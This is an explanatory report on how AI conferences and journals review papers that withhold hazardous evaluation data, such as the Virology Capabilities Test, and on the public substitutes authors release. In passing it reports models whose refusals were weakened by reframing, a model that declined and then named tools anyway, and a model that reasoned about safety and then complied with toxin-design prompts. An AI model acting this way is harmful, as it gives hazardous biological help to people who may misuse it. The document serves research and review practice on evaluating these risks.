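# Peer review of AI papers that withhold hazardous evaluation data

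## What authors withhold, and what peer review expects to see

In peer review, a conference or journal asks researchers who had no part in a paper to judge it before publication. Reviewers of artificial intelligence (AI) research usually expect to see artifacts as well as the text, meaning the data, code or other material on which the results rest, so that another group could repeat the work. Papers about dangerous capabilities often cannot meet that expectation in full. Their authors report whether an AI system can help with a task such as growing a virus or breaking into a server, but they withhold part of the test because publishing it could help someone do harm.

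The experiment behind such a paper is a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which evaluators give a model tasks that a person planning harm would have to master, or legitimate tasks that need the same skills. They score the responses and usually compare the scores with those of human experts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by SecureBio (a biosecurity research organisation) and the Center for AI Safety, is one of the best-known evaluations of this kind. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common benchmarks in its field. The test measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or micrograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

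SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built its question set. Sixty-eight virologists, with just under six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then gave the questions to non-experts with a web browser and removed the ones the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which contain an image.

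In the multiple-response format, a model sees between four and ten statements and must pick out the true ones. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models that anyone can download), ran a later version of the test. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a response earns a point only if the chosen set matches the correct set exactly. If two of five statements are true, a model that picks those two and one more earns no point.

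*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on subsets of the test that SecureBio matched to their declared specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model then tested, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own subsets.

Newer models score higher. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest figure, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), is about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both on the original test and on VCT-v2, a revision meant to be harder to pass by shortcuts. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for this run, and the score excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get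 less.

The public cannot download the questions. In an undated project description, apparently meant for the question writers, SecureBio said the test would not be open access and reserved the right to withhold it, publish part of it or grant access under conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the test, says in *Latest from the FMF* that the dataset is available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. Users have to request it. Developers do get access; Reflection AI ran all 107 text-only questions of the 279 in VCT-v2 on its own model and twelve others. The Forum's list does not include conference reviewers, so a reviewer would qualify only by belonging to one of the listed groups.

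### Four kinds of withheld material

A test item consists of a question or task and its answer or scoring rule, and authors can withhold either part separately. Withholding the question is the more familiar choice. SecureBio does this with the VCT, and *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes three related tests as non-public too. Authors sometimes withhold nearly everything. The Frontier Model Forum paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and announced that the dataset, software and accompanying papers would all undergo an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would itself do harm, before any release.

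Answers and rubrics are often more sensitive than the questions because they contain the expert's solution. World-Class Biology, one of SecureBio's non-public tests, has 96 free-form questions. According to Reflection AI, each comes with a reference explanation and a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it. Without the rubric, an outsider can judge whether a question is relevant and hard, but not whether the answers were marked correctly. This matters in practice because SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with its answer key.

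Elicitation details are the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Most of these details are harmless, and they can change a score substantially. Reflection AI reports that it ran each benchmark three times, at the highest reasoning effort and with a cap of 65,536 tokens (word fragments) on each output. It also found and corrected for a formatting fault. Some models had copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which caused the software to count clear answers as missing. A reader who didn't know about such a fault could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of virology knowledge.

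Other elicitation details are dangerous in themselves. SecureBio found that harmless-sounding framings could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals in some cases. Another scientist would need the exact wording of a successful framing to repeat the finding, but a malicious user would want it too. The same is true of a recipe for training the refusals out of a downloadable model.

The last kind of withheld material is model output. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report quotes a reply in which the model declines to recommend a protein design tool, then names suitable tools anyway. The report replaces the dual-use objective (usable for both beneficial and harmful ends) and the correct answers with text in square brackets. Readers can see that the model refused and then helped, but they have to trust SecureBio that the bracketed answers were correct.

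### Four reasons for withholding

The risk of misuse is the reason for withholding data that sets these papers apart from other machine learning papers, and it is a stronger reason for some tests than for others. SecureBio left a small portion of virology out of the VCT because it judged the material too hazardous, and it stresses that every technique in the test is a standard method used daily in beneficial research. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is also non-public, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons. The misuse argument for secrecy looks considerably stronger for that test than for the VCT.

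Publishing test questions can make later scores less reliable, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published question and its answer may end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score would then partly reflect memory. Publishing the VCT's questions and answers would undermine the test immediately, because SecureBio kept only questions that a web search could not answer. Some evaluators go further and build tests from unpublished results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, in which a model must predict the outcomes of experiments. The test draws on 21 private results from seven academics.

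Authors also withhold data for commercial reasons, though they have less reason to say so. A developer may not want rivals to learn how it gets the most out of its models. Evaluators have commercial interests too. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio now licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies, as a step towards more durable funding, and a test that anyone could download would be hard to license. This does not show that money explains SecureBio's secrecy, and the other motives are plausible on their own, but an outsider cannot tell which of them is responsible.

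The last reason comes from computer security. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes how the model found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. Irregular describes this and other findings only in general terms because the flaws may still be present in systems in use, and it is reporting them to those responsible for the software.

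Venue rules on release treat these reasons differently, and the reasons also call for different remedies. A vulnerability loses most of its sensitivity once the vendor has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Authors worried about contamination can still show the questions to a few reviewers in confidence, provided none of them pastes the questions into a chatbot. A company might accept a confidentiality agreement. Hazardous biological knowledge cannot be patched, and each additional reader adds a little risk.

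### How a paper passes through review

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the largest. The review cycle is broadly the same each year, though details change. Authors upload a paper by a fixed deadline, often with a supplement of appendices, code or data. The organisers desk-reject papers that break a submission rule, such as one on length or anonymity, which means turning them away without a full review. Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers, commonly three or four. Reviewers are unpaid volunteers, many of them doctoral students, who read a handful of papers in a few weeks alongside their own work.

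Each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper, and the authors reply. An area chair, a more senior volunteer who handles a batch of papers, leads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection to the programme chairs, who run the selection. If the paper is accepted, the authors have until the camera-ready deadline, usually some weeks later, to submit the final version.

Review at these conferences is normally double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. This anonymity is harder to keep when material is available only on request. A reviewer who asked SecureBio for the VCT questions would have to say who she was, and if SecureBio's staff had written the paper, they could guess why she was asking. Organisers match reviewers to papers by expertise and screen them for conflicts of interest, but they do not run security checks and largely trust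 reviewers to keep material confidential.

Much of the exchange may also become public. Many machine learning conferences run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that can show reports and replies to anyone. ICLR has long posted submissions and reviews during the discussion, while other conferences wait until after their decisions. If an author describes a withheld prompt in more detail to persuade a doubtful reviewer, that description may become public too.

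Journals, by contrast, have no common deadline. An editor, who may be a full-time professional or a working academic, decides whether a paper merits review, picks two or three specialists to review it and can ask for several rounds of revision over many months. The reviewers often know the authors' names. The editor deals with the authors directly and can bring in an outside adviser, such as a biosecurity specialist, which makes it easier to arrange for one trusted person to read what the paper leaves out. Whether a journal does this depends on its policy.

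### Results that no venue reviews

Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities goes through neither process. Developers publish it in system cards (also called model cards or model reports), which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These usually appear on the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month, OpenAI had logged several changes, including new values for a set of health evaluations that it had run with the wrong configuration. The log is a useful record, but OpenAI decided what to correct and when, and did so after publication.

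Outside evaluators supply some of the missing scrutiny. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. With OpenAI's biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused all of them. Journal reviewers rarely have such a direct effect. However, SecureBio was testing the model rather than reviewing OpenAI's account of its own tests, and it could do so only because OpenAI gave it access.

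Developers' own reports leave out much of what a proposed disclosure standard asks for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out that standard, which covers chemical and biological tests, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with it. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any one test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19, and the VCT was one of the tests for which it met 5.

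## Data and code release rules at machine learning venues

A venue can place three different duties on authors who withhold material. It can require them to give reviewers the data and code during review, to release the same material publicly after acceptance, or only to explain what is missing and why. These duties are easy to confuse because a single public download link satisfies all of them, but the differences matter when a test is hazardous. Authors who would show their test items to reviewers in confidence may still refuse to publish them, and a venue that asks only for an explanation can accept a paper whose test items no reviewer has seen. The outcome for a paper on dangerous capabilities therefore depends heavily on the venue and, at NeurIPS, on the track.

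### The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track

NeurIPS has a separate track for papers whose main contribution is a dataset or an evaluation. The organisers renamed it from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) defined evaluation to include audits, user studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The organisers also welcome negative results, so a paper that finds a model unable to help with a dangerous task fits the track. Papers do not need to introduce new data to qualify.

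In its 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS requires authors to make data and code available to all reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs at the time of submission, "without a personal request to the PI" (the principal investigator, or lead researcher). Non-compliance "justifies" desk rejection, according to the call. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS warns only that a submission with inaccessible data "may" be desk rejected, so the organisers seem to keep some discretion.

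According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026), data and code do not count as supplementary material. Both were due in final form with the paper on 6 May 2026, so authors could not wait until after review to decide what to release. The organisers also reserve the right to remove a paper if its dataset later changes in a way that invalidates the reviews. A team that showed reviewers a full test and then published a trimmed one would risk removal.

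Authors give NeurIPS a link to the data and a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard machine-readable format. The file must include "Responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Software checks whether the link works and the description is complete, and reviewers receive the report. Authors can host the data on their own site or on one of four preferred platforms. Two of these, Kaggle and Harvard Dataverse, can create a private preview link, which opens the dataset only to people who have the address. For the other two, Hugging Face and OpenML, NeurIPS lists public sharing at submission as a requirement, so an author who used either for a hazardous test would release it before any reviewer had read the paper.

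NeurIPS requires code at submission when the main contribution is a reusable executable artifact whose workings reviewers must inspect to judge the claims, such as a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment, a data generator or a software tool. For analytical, empirical, conceptual or methodological papers, it encourages code but does not require it, provided that the paper has enough detail for a meaningful review. Authors who omit code must justify the omission on the submission form. NeurIPS tells reviewers to assess that justification and decide whether they can judge the claims without the code. If they cannot, NeurIPS may reject the paper.

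In its call, NeurIPS requires authors to document the code and data for every accepted paper and make them public by the camera-ready deadline. Authors who miss the deadline risk removal from the conference and its proceedings. The more natural reading is that this requirement covers only what authors had to submit, though read literally it also covers analytical papers, which the code rule exempts. It clearly covers new datasets, and a private preview link only postpones their publication until the camera-ready deadline.

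### Hold-out sets and gated access

NeurIPS allows two exceptions to full public release. The first is for a private hold-out set, a part of the test that the authors keep unpublished so that nobody can train a model on it. The paper must describe this set. The main contribution "should be the publicly released portion" of the dataset, and that portion must follow the ordinary hosting rules. It may include a public test set that the authors collected with the same protocol as the private one.

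The organisers mention contamination as a reason for keeping a set private, but they introduce it with "e.g.", so this exception does not rule out other reasons, such as hazard. They also set no minimum share for the public portion. A paper with 200 public and 100 private items would probably satisfy them. With 30 public and 300 private items, the authors would have to argue that the 30 are the real contribution, and a reviewer could fairly ask why the main results come from the other 300.

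The second departure is gated access, which NeurIPS calls credentialized access. The condition has several parts, and a dataset must meet all of them:

- The gate must be necessary for the public good. NeurIPS gives ethically sensitive medical data as an example.
- An established procedure for granting access must already be in place.
- That procedure must be open to a large section of the public.
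- It must give a rapid response and rapid access to the data.
- Somebody must guarantee to maintain it for many years.

The NeurIPS organisers model gated access on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data that admits anyone who learns how to handle data about human subjects and agrees to the rules. NeurIPS describes gated access as exceptional and forbids authors to use it for other purposes, such as shielding data behind a data transfer agreement (a contract between the institutions that send and receive the data). Misuse can lead to desk rejection, and the organisers say they will check whether the procedure is necessary, open and efficient.

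Reviewers also need access to gated data. NeurIPS suggests that authors send them a private preview link or the login details of a shared account, so that no reviewer has to apply by name. This does not resolve the wider conflict between anonymous reviewing and vetted access, because authors cannot tell who is using a shared login. NeurIPS also lets reviewers request access instructions through OpenReview, provided they discuss nothing else of substance with the authors at that stage. Reviewers who cannot get access, or who think the restrictions violate the policy, report this to the area chair.

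### The Virology Capabilities Test as a submission

The VCT is a useful example because its access policy is known in outline. The questions are private, but certain specialist groups can request them. The table covers a hypothetical submission of the VCT by SecureBio to the 2026 track on those terms.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the track | Pass | The VCT is a new benchmark with a human comparison |
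| Croissant file and Responsible AI fields | Pass | SecureBio could describe the dataset fully without revealing a question |
| Reviewer access without a personal request | Fail, but easy to repair | Users now have to apply |
| Code | Probably pass | The scoring rule is simple and harmless to publish |
| Public release by the camera-ready deadline | Fail | SecureBio keeps all the questions private |
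| Hold-out exception | Fail | The test has no released portion |
| Gated access: necessary for the public good | Unclear | NeurIPS does not mention misuse as a reason |
| Gated access: open to a large section of the public | Probably fail | Only specialist groups qualify |
| Gated access: rapid | Unclear | SecureBio would have to show how quickly it answers requests |
| Gated access: maintained for many years | Unclear | This depends on SecureBio's funding |

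SecureBio could fix its failure to give reviewers access in an afternoon by putting the test on Kaggle behind a private link. The reviewers, the area chair and the senior area chair would then each have more than 300 questions with their answers. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook, which governs both tracks, requires them to keep submissions confidential and to use submitted code and data only for reviewing. The Evaluations and Datasets track also bans reviewers from using language models, which closes the most likely route for a question to reach a developer's training data. These rules protect reasonably well against contamination but much less well against misuse, because anyone with the link can pass it on and the organisers do not vet reviewers for security.

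SecureBio might prefer to show reviewers the questions without the answers. It is unclear whether that would count as access to the dataset. Reviewers are told to examine how authors designed tasks and selected items. They could do much of that from the questions alone, but they could not tell whether the answer key was right.

The code requirement is less of a problem because a short script that applies the VCT's all-or-nothing scoring rule reveals nothing hazardous. SecureBio could supply the script with a few invented questions so that it runs. NeurIPS's rules are not fully consistent about whether SecureBio would have to do so. The call for papers lists a benchmark suite among the artifacts that need code, while the reviewing guidelines for new benchmarks only "strongly" encourage code and tell reviewers to weigh the justification if it is missing.

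To use the hold-out exception, SecureBio would have to write a different paper. If it published 100 of the 322 questions and kept the rest private, those 100 would have to be the main contribution. But o3's published score comes from the whole test, and the comparison with virologists comes from subsets of it. SecureBio could recalculate both on the public portion, with wider margins of error. Publication would also end the protection of those 100 questions, since developers' training data would soon include them. If SecureBio released only the least hazardous questions, the public portion would no longer represent the test.

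This leaves gated access as the only route that would keep the whole test out of general circulation. The gate must first be shown to be necessary, and a reviewer could honestly decide that either way. SecureBio describes the test as drawing on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom find in textbooks. If that is right, publishing the answers would put in writing something that is hard to find now. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* calls the ability to troubleshoot at expert level inherently dual-use. But the techniques are standard, and SecureBio had already left out the most hazardous virology. The test is also kept secret to prevent contamination and possibly to protect licence income, and NeurIPS does not accept gates that serve those purposes.

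The condition that the procedure be open to a large section of the public is harder to meet, and it suits hazardous data poorly. Medical data are sensitive mainly because a careless user could expose a patient. A course and a signed agreement reduce that risk, so admitting everyone who completes them does little harm. With virology data, the concern is a user who intends harm. Such a person would take the course and sign, so opening the procedure to more people weakens its protection. Even an open procedure keeps the questions away from web crawlers and records who downloaded them. That might be enough for the VCT, which avoids the most dangerous material, but a procedure as open as PhysioNet's would be hard to defend for SecureBio's test on pathogens with potential use in weapons.

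SecureBio could probably bring the VCT within the rules by giving access to any researcher with a verified identity and some biosafety training, publishing a response time for requests, and committing to run the access scheme for a decade. The organisers would have clear grounds to desk-reject the paper under the current access terms.

### Papers that only analyse results on a hidden set

Many papers on dangerous capabilities only report how several models scored on a test that somebody else built. Reflection AI's comparison of thirteen models on the VCT's text-only questions could become such a paper.

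NeurIPS has no rule written for papers that use an existing private dataset. It tells authors that a submission without new data need not follow the data-hosting guidelines, but it says this in answer to a question about evaluation environments, theoretical frameworks and audits that use publicly available data. A separate answer covers papers that rely on existing public datasets and expects publicly accessible links to the sources. A paper that uses an existing private dataset would probably pass the desk check, since it has no new dataset to host and the software therefore has nothing to test.

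Reviewers could still reject a paper that withholds its test. For audits of earlier evaluations and for empirical analyses, NeurIPS tells reviewers that if the authors provide no code, "claims must be independently verifiable". A reviewer can check a table of thirteen scores for correct arithmetic and sensible error margins, and can judge whether the conclusions follow from it, but she cannot verify the scores without the test. Authors could argue that the scores are verifiable in principle, because another qualified group can apply to SecureBio and run the same models, but each reviewer would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

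The reviewing guidelines apply the dataset rules to any submission that introduces a new dataset, "regardless of the contribution type", so a paper that introduces a hidden test must follow them even if its authors describe it as an analysis. A table of scores that fails because the authors wrote the questions can pass if another organisation wrote them, although reviewers know equally little about the questions in both cases. This gives authors an incentive to publish a hidden test first as a technical report, which no venue reviews, and to submit the analysis afterwards. The organisers might still treat the test as part of the contribution, and the rules set no age at which a dataset stops being new.

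Red-teaming papers raise a similar question about elicitation details. NeurIPS groups red-teaming with user studies, for which the mandatory checks cover ethics approval and fair pay for participants, but not code. Reviewers still have to ask whether the paper describes the task protocols clearly enough for others to reproduce the study. A paper that reports a successful way around a model's refusals but withholds the wording of its prompts would therefore risk lower scores from reviewers. If the paper presented its collection of prompts as a contribution in its own right, the collection would count as a dataset and the hosting rules would apply in full.

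### The NeurIPS main track

NeurIPS asks for much less in its main track. Its code and data guidelines strongly encourage authors to submit code if their main contribution depends on an experiment, and encourage them to submit any new dataset. The 2026 handbook keeps that approach. Authors can upload code and data in a file of up to 100 megabytes, which reviewers must keep strictly confidential. The handbook asks authors to describe any restrictions on access to a dataset in the paper, and to explain why if they cannot follow its suggestions on data.

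At NeurIPS, authors give most of their explanation for withholding data or code in a sixteen-question checklist included in the 2026 paper template. They answer each question yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers desk-reject papers that lack the checklist, and they publish the final answers with the paper so readers can see the reasons authors gave for withholding something.

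In item 5 of its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. It recognises that release may be impossible and accepts "no" as an answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for leaving out code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. This rule mentions only code, so an author who withholds data may answer "no" but has no equally explicit protection from a reviewer who objects.

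Item 4, the more demanding one, covers whether the paper discloses everything a reader needs to reproduce the main results, to the extent that this affects the claims, even if the code and data are not released. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably, but it accepts several ways of meeting the requirement, including detailed instructions and access to a hosted model. Access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

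The VCT's current access policy fits that description fairly well, even though NeurIPS wrote the passage about models. SecureBio could answer "no" on item 5, citing the risk of misuse, and "yes" on item 4 because qualified researchers can obtain the test. Such an arrangement would thus have a reasonable chance in the main track, though it would probably fail in the Evaluations and Datasets track. Authors who withhold elicitation details from everyone are in a weaker position. Item 6 calls for all the training and test details that a reader needs to understand the results, and if nobody outside the team can obtain the prompts, outsiders have no way to reproduce the results either.

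Authors in the main track have little opportunity to provide withheld material after submission. They may not upload files or post links during the discussion with reviewers. The only exception is that they can send the area chair an anonymous link to code if reviewers have asked for it. The handbook has no such exception for data, so an author who wants reviewers to see test items in confidence should include them in the original upload.

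NeurIPS tells authors to choose a track by their paper's main contribution, does not let them switch afterwards, and warns that misplaced papers risk desk rejection, so they cannot simply choose the easier track. A paper that introduces the VCT belongs in Evaluations and Datasets because the test is the contribution. A paper that proposes a new way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and uses the VCT only to show that the method works, belongs in the main track. Even if both papers withheld the same questions, NeurIPS would require the first to publish the test and the second to explain why the questions were withheld.

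### ICML and ICLR

ICML and ICLR encourage authors to share code but do not require data release for ordinary papers. They differ from NeurIPS mainly in how much of the submitted material later becomes public, which is important when the material is hazardous.

For its 2026 conference, ICML required authors to support their claims with reproducible experiments, sound theory or both. According to the author instructions, the organisers also consider reproducibility and easy availability of code in their decisions. On the six-point scale for reviewers, an "accept" calls for good to excellent reproducibility, and inadequate reproducibility is listed as an example of a reason to reject. Withholding test items breaks no ICML rule, but it may lower a paper's scores by an amount that depends on the reviewer.

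A 2026 policy change made it harder to share data confidentially with reviewers at ICML. To improve accountability, ICML now publishes the original submission and supplementary material of each accepted paper alongside the final version, the reviews and the discussion. Any test item an author uploads for reviewers therefore becomes public if the paper is accepted. ICML also forbids reviewers to share submissions or use them for other purposes, but that confidentiality ends with acceptance. The organisers welcome the use of anonymous online repositories, but the link would be in the supplement and so would become public too. It is therefore sensible for an author with hazardous data to upload none of it, though reviewers then see no more than the eventual readers will.

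In its guidelines for the 2027 conference, ICLR commits to releasing submissions and reviews to the public whether or not it accepts the paper. Authors who withdraw after the submission deadline cannot delete what they uploaded, and their paper stays online under their names. A hazardous prompt in an appendix would therefore remain public even if the authors noticed the mistake a week later.

ICLR describes three ways to share code anonymously and points out that the first two, a file in the supplement and a link in the paper, make the code public. The third is a comment, visible only to reviewers and area chairs, that links to an anonymous repository. This method might also work for hazardous test items, since the guidelines mention it only for code but don't exclude other material, and the comment works the same way whatever it links to. The drawback is that authors can post the comment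 only once the discussion forums are open. ICLR scheduled the release of reviews and the start of public discussion for the same day, 29 October 2026. If the forums open only then, reviewers will see the private material after they have written their first assessment.

ICLR also recommends, but does not require, two short statements that authors can use to explain an omission. A reproducibility statement points readers to the parts of the paper that would help them repeat the work. An ethics statement can address concerns such as dataset releases and "potentially harmful insights". A VCT paper could meet every formal requirement at ICLR without showing the test to anyone, and the reviewers would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

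### ACL Rolling Review, TMLR and IJCAI

ACL Rolling Review is a shared service that reviews papers for the main conferences on language technology. On the review form it used in 2025, reviewers rated reproducibility from 1 to 5. A 3 covered work whose evaluation data were not widely available, and a 2 covered a contribution that depended on data available only within the authors' institution or consortium. The VCT would score about 3, because outsiders can apply for access, while a test that a company keeps to itself would score 2. Because the scale measures only how hard the work would be to reproduce, a team that withholds data for safety scores the same as one that withholds them for profit.

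*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with rolling submissions, has judged papers since its launch in 2022 on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. Neither criterion requires authors to release data. A reviewer who thinks a withheld test leaves a claim unsupported can object under the first criterion, and authors can often resolve the objection by narrowing the claim.

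IJCAI, a general AI conference, gives the fullest account of legitimate reasons for not sharing. Its 2026 guidance mentions privacy and intellectual property concerns, data that are proprietary or hard to anonymise, and software that the authors cannot make open. IJCAI does not strictly require sharing, but it expects results to be reproducible in principle. For software, this means a description good enough for somebody else to write the program again. This standard works less well for a test. SecureBio could describe how it collected and filtered its questions, and another team could follow the same steps. But that team would end up with different questions, and a model's score on them could differ from its VCT score for reasons nobody could trace.

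### Which rules mention hazard

None of the 2026 and 2027 release rules above lists danger to the public as a ground for withholding test items. The Evaluations and Datasets track comes closest. Its public-good condition for gated access is broad enough to include misuse, although the only example is medical. NeurIPS also gives reviewers an example of a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack an appropriate gate, and treats this as a case for ethics review. SecureBio could cite that example to support a gate for the VCT, but it would still have to show that its procedure was open, fast and lasting.

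In the NeurIPS main track, the checklist item on data and code does not mention hazard. The examples of acceptable justifications elsewhere on the form are mundane, such as the amount of computation needed for error bars. The handbook lists specialised hardware and paid-for software as reasons why submitted code may not run by itself. However, the checklist item on broader impacts suggests gated release of models as one way to limit harm, and a separate item asks about safeguards for data and models with a high risk of misuse. An author can reasonably refer to these two items when answering "no" on data, but NeurIPS has not connected them to the data and code item.

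ICML's instructions on code and supplementary material do not mention hazard. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to identify risks that come directly from their methods or data and to give a rationale for their decisions. Those decisions could include withholding data or code, though ICML does not say so. ICLR lists both dataset release and harmful insights as topics for its ethics statement, but does not say whether a harmful insight excuses an author from sharing. IJCAI's reasons for not sharing concern privacy and ownership.

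When a venue has no rule on hazardous data, the effect on authors depends on whether it requires release. Where sharing is voluntary, an author who fears misuse needs no exception and only has to persuade the reviewers. In the Evaluations and Datasets track, where release is compulsory, the same author has to qualify for an exception that NeurIPS wrote with patient records in mind. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, which applies to both tracks, authors should provide enough information to reproduce their results, and should release models with a high dual-use risk only with safeguards. NeurIPS does not say which takes priority when the information needed to reproduce a result is itself hazardous.

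## Public substitutes for hazardous test items

Authors who cannot publish a hazardous test often publish a safer or partial test set instead. Reviewers can examine this public substitute, and other researchers can build on it. It can also bring a paper within a venue's rules, since the NeurIPS hold-out exception allows a private portion if the public portion is the main contribution. However, researchers may not learn much about the hazard from the substitute.

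Authors use four kinds of substitute, and some papers combine them.

| Substitute | What the authors publish | What an outsider can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions | Complete questions on topics close to the hazardous ones, with nothing dangerous in them | Score any model | The topics are not the ones that matter most |
| Released subset | Some of the real test items | Score any model on the published part | The published part may be easier or safer than the rest |
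| Sanitised version | The test items with dangerous details removed or replaced | Check the design and the range of topics | A model often cannot be tested on what is left |
| Examples only | A few test items in the paper | Judge the style and difficulty of those items | The authors chose them |

### Proxy questions in WMDP

The best-known proxy test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that existing evaluations of hazardous capabilities were private and covered few misuse scenarios, which kept outsiders from studying how to reduce the risk. They wanted a public test for research on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. The ICML 2024 version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

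The WMDP team sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, from general science at the bottom to direct instructions for a weapon, such as a smallpox "cookbook", at the top. The benchmark's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and reverse genetics (techniques for reconstructing viruses). Each question concerns a precursor, neighbour or component of the top-level knowledge. For cyberweapons, the team asked about separate parts, such as the payload and the trigger.

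The team then immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the release complied with US export controls. In biosecurity, the team removed 122 sensitive questions, roughly one for every ten that it published. It kept them as a private set and later used them to test the proxy.

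### Partial release in LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, keeps some of its questions private. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes LAB-Bench as a test of practical research work, including searching literature, reading figures, using databases and finding faults in laboratory protocols. Concern about misuse is unlikely to be the main reason for keeping questions private because, as Epoch AI points out, LAB-Bench was not designed to measure risky dual-use capabilities.

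Contamination is a more likely reason. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones. This check assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which authors can arrange by choosing the private questions at random. Authors who withhold questions based on hazard cannot choose them at random, so a gap in scores could have several causes.

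*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, ICML 2026) is a benchmark with three tasks for AI agents, meaning models that can use software tools. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can order and join together. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get DNA past the checks that synthesis companies run on orders.

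Liu and colleagues leave the prompt for Screening Evasion out of the paper, but they describe the goal, tools and scoring criteria in general terms and report how models and human experts scored. Readers therefore know roughly what the score means, though they cannot run the task themselves. ICML accepted the paper in this form, so withholding the most sensitive prompt does not necessarily prevent acceptance at a venue where sharing is voluntary.

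### Sanitised prompts and selected examples

Two 2026 preprints released less. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested whether rewording a restricted biomedical request makes a model disclose more. They wrote 24 scenarios and put each into four kinds of framing, with five wordings per framing, for a total of 480 prompts. The public descriptions replace restricted entities, materials and operating conditions with abstract placeholders.

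An outsider can use these descriptions to check that the scenarios are distinct and cover sensible topics, but cannot reproduce the scores, because replacing a named material with a placeholder changes the request and probably makes it less alarming. Authors could instead swap a dangerous organism for a harmless relative, so that the item still works as a test. The item would then be a proxy, and a model might respond to it differently than to the original.

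Sanitised text can still be enough for some purposes. Zhu and colleagues had annotators grade a sample of responses using the sanitised objective, the full response and a list of the details that would make an answer dangerous. A confidential reviewer checking the grading might therefore need the responses and that list more than the original prompts.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, built SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 prompts to design toxin-like proteins. Their code is public, but they review each request for the prompts or for the weights of a classifier that blocks such prompts. The paper includes three shortened responses from one open-weight model. The model refuses in one, reasons about safety but complies anyway in another, and complies without considering safety in the third.

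For most readers, this amounts to an example-only release. The examples explain the behaviour well but do not show how common it is, and readers cannot treat hand-picked items as a random sample. Even so, a few examples are much better than none. Epoch AI found results from publicly described benchmarks easier to interpret, partly because sample questions are usually available. For most other evaluations of biological risk, it could do little more than trust the developers' claims.

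### From a public score to a hazard

A score on the public items is evidence of danger only if it tracks the score on the hidden items, and the hidden score tracks how much the model would help somebody cause harm.

Moderate evidence for each relationship is not enough, because correlations do not pass along a chain. Suppose that, across a set of models, the public score correlates with the hidden score at *r*₁ and the hidden score correlates with the hazard at *r*₂. The correlation between the public score and the hazard can then lie anywhere in the range

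*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

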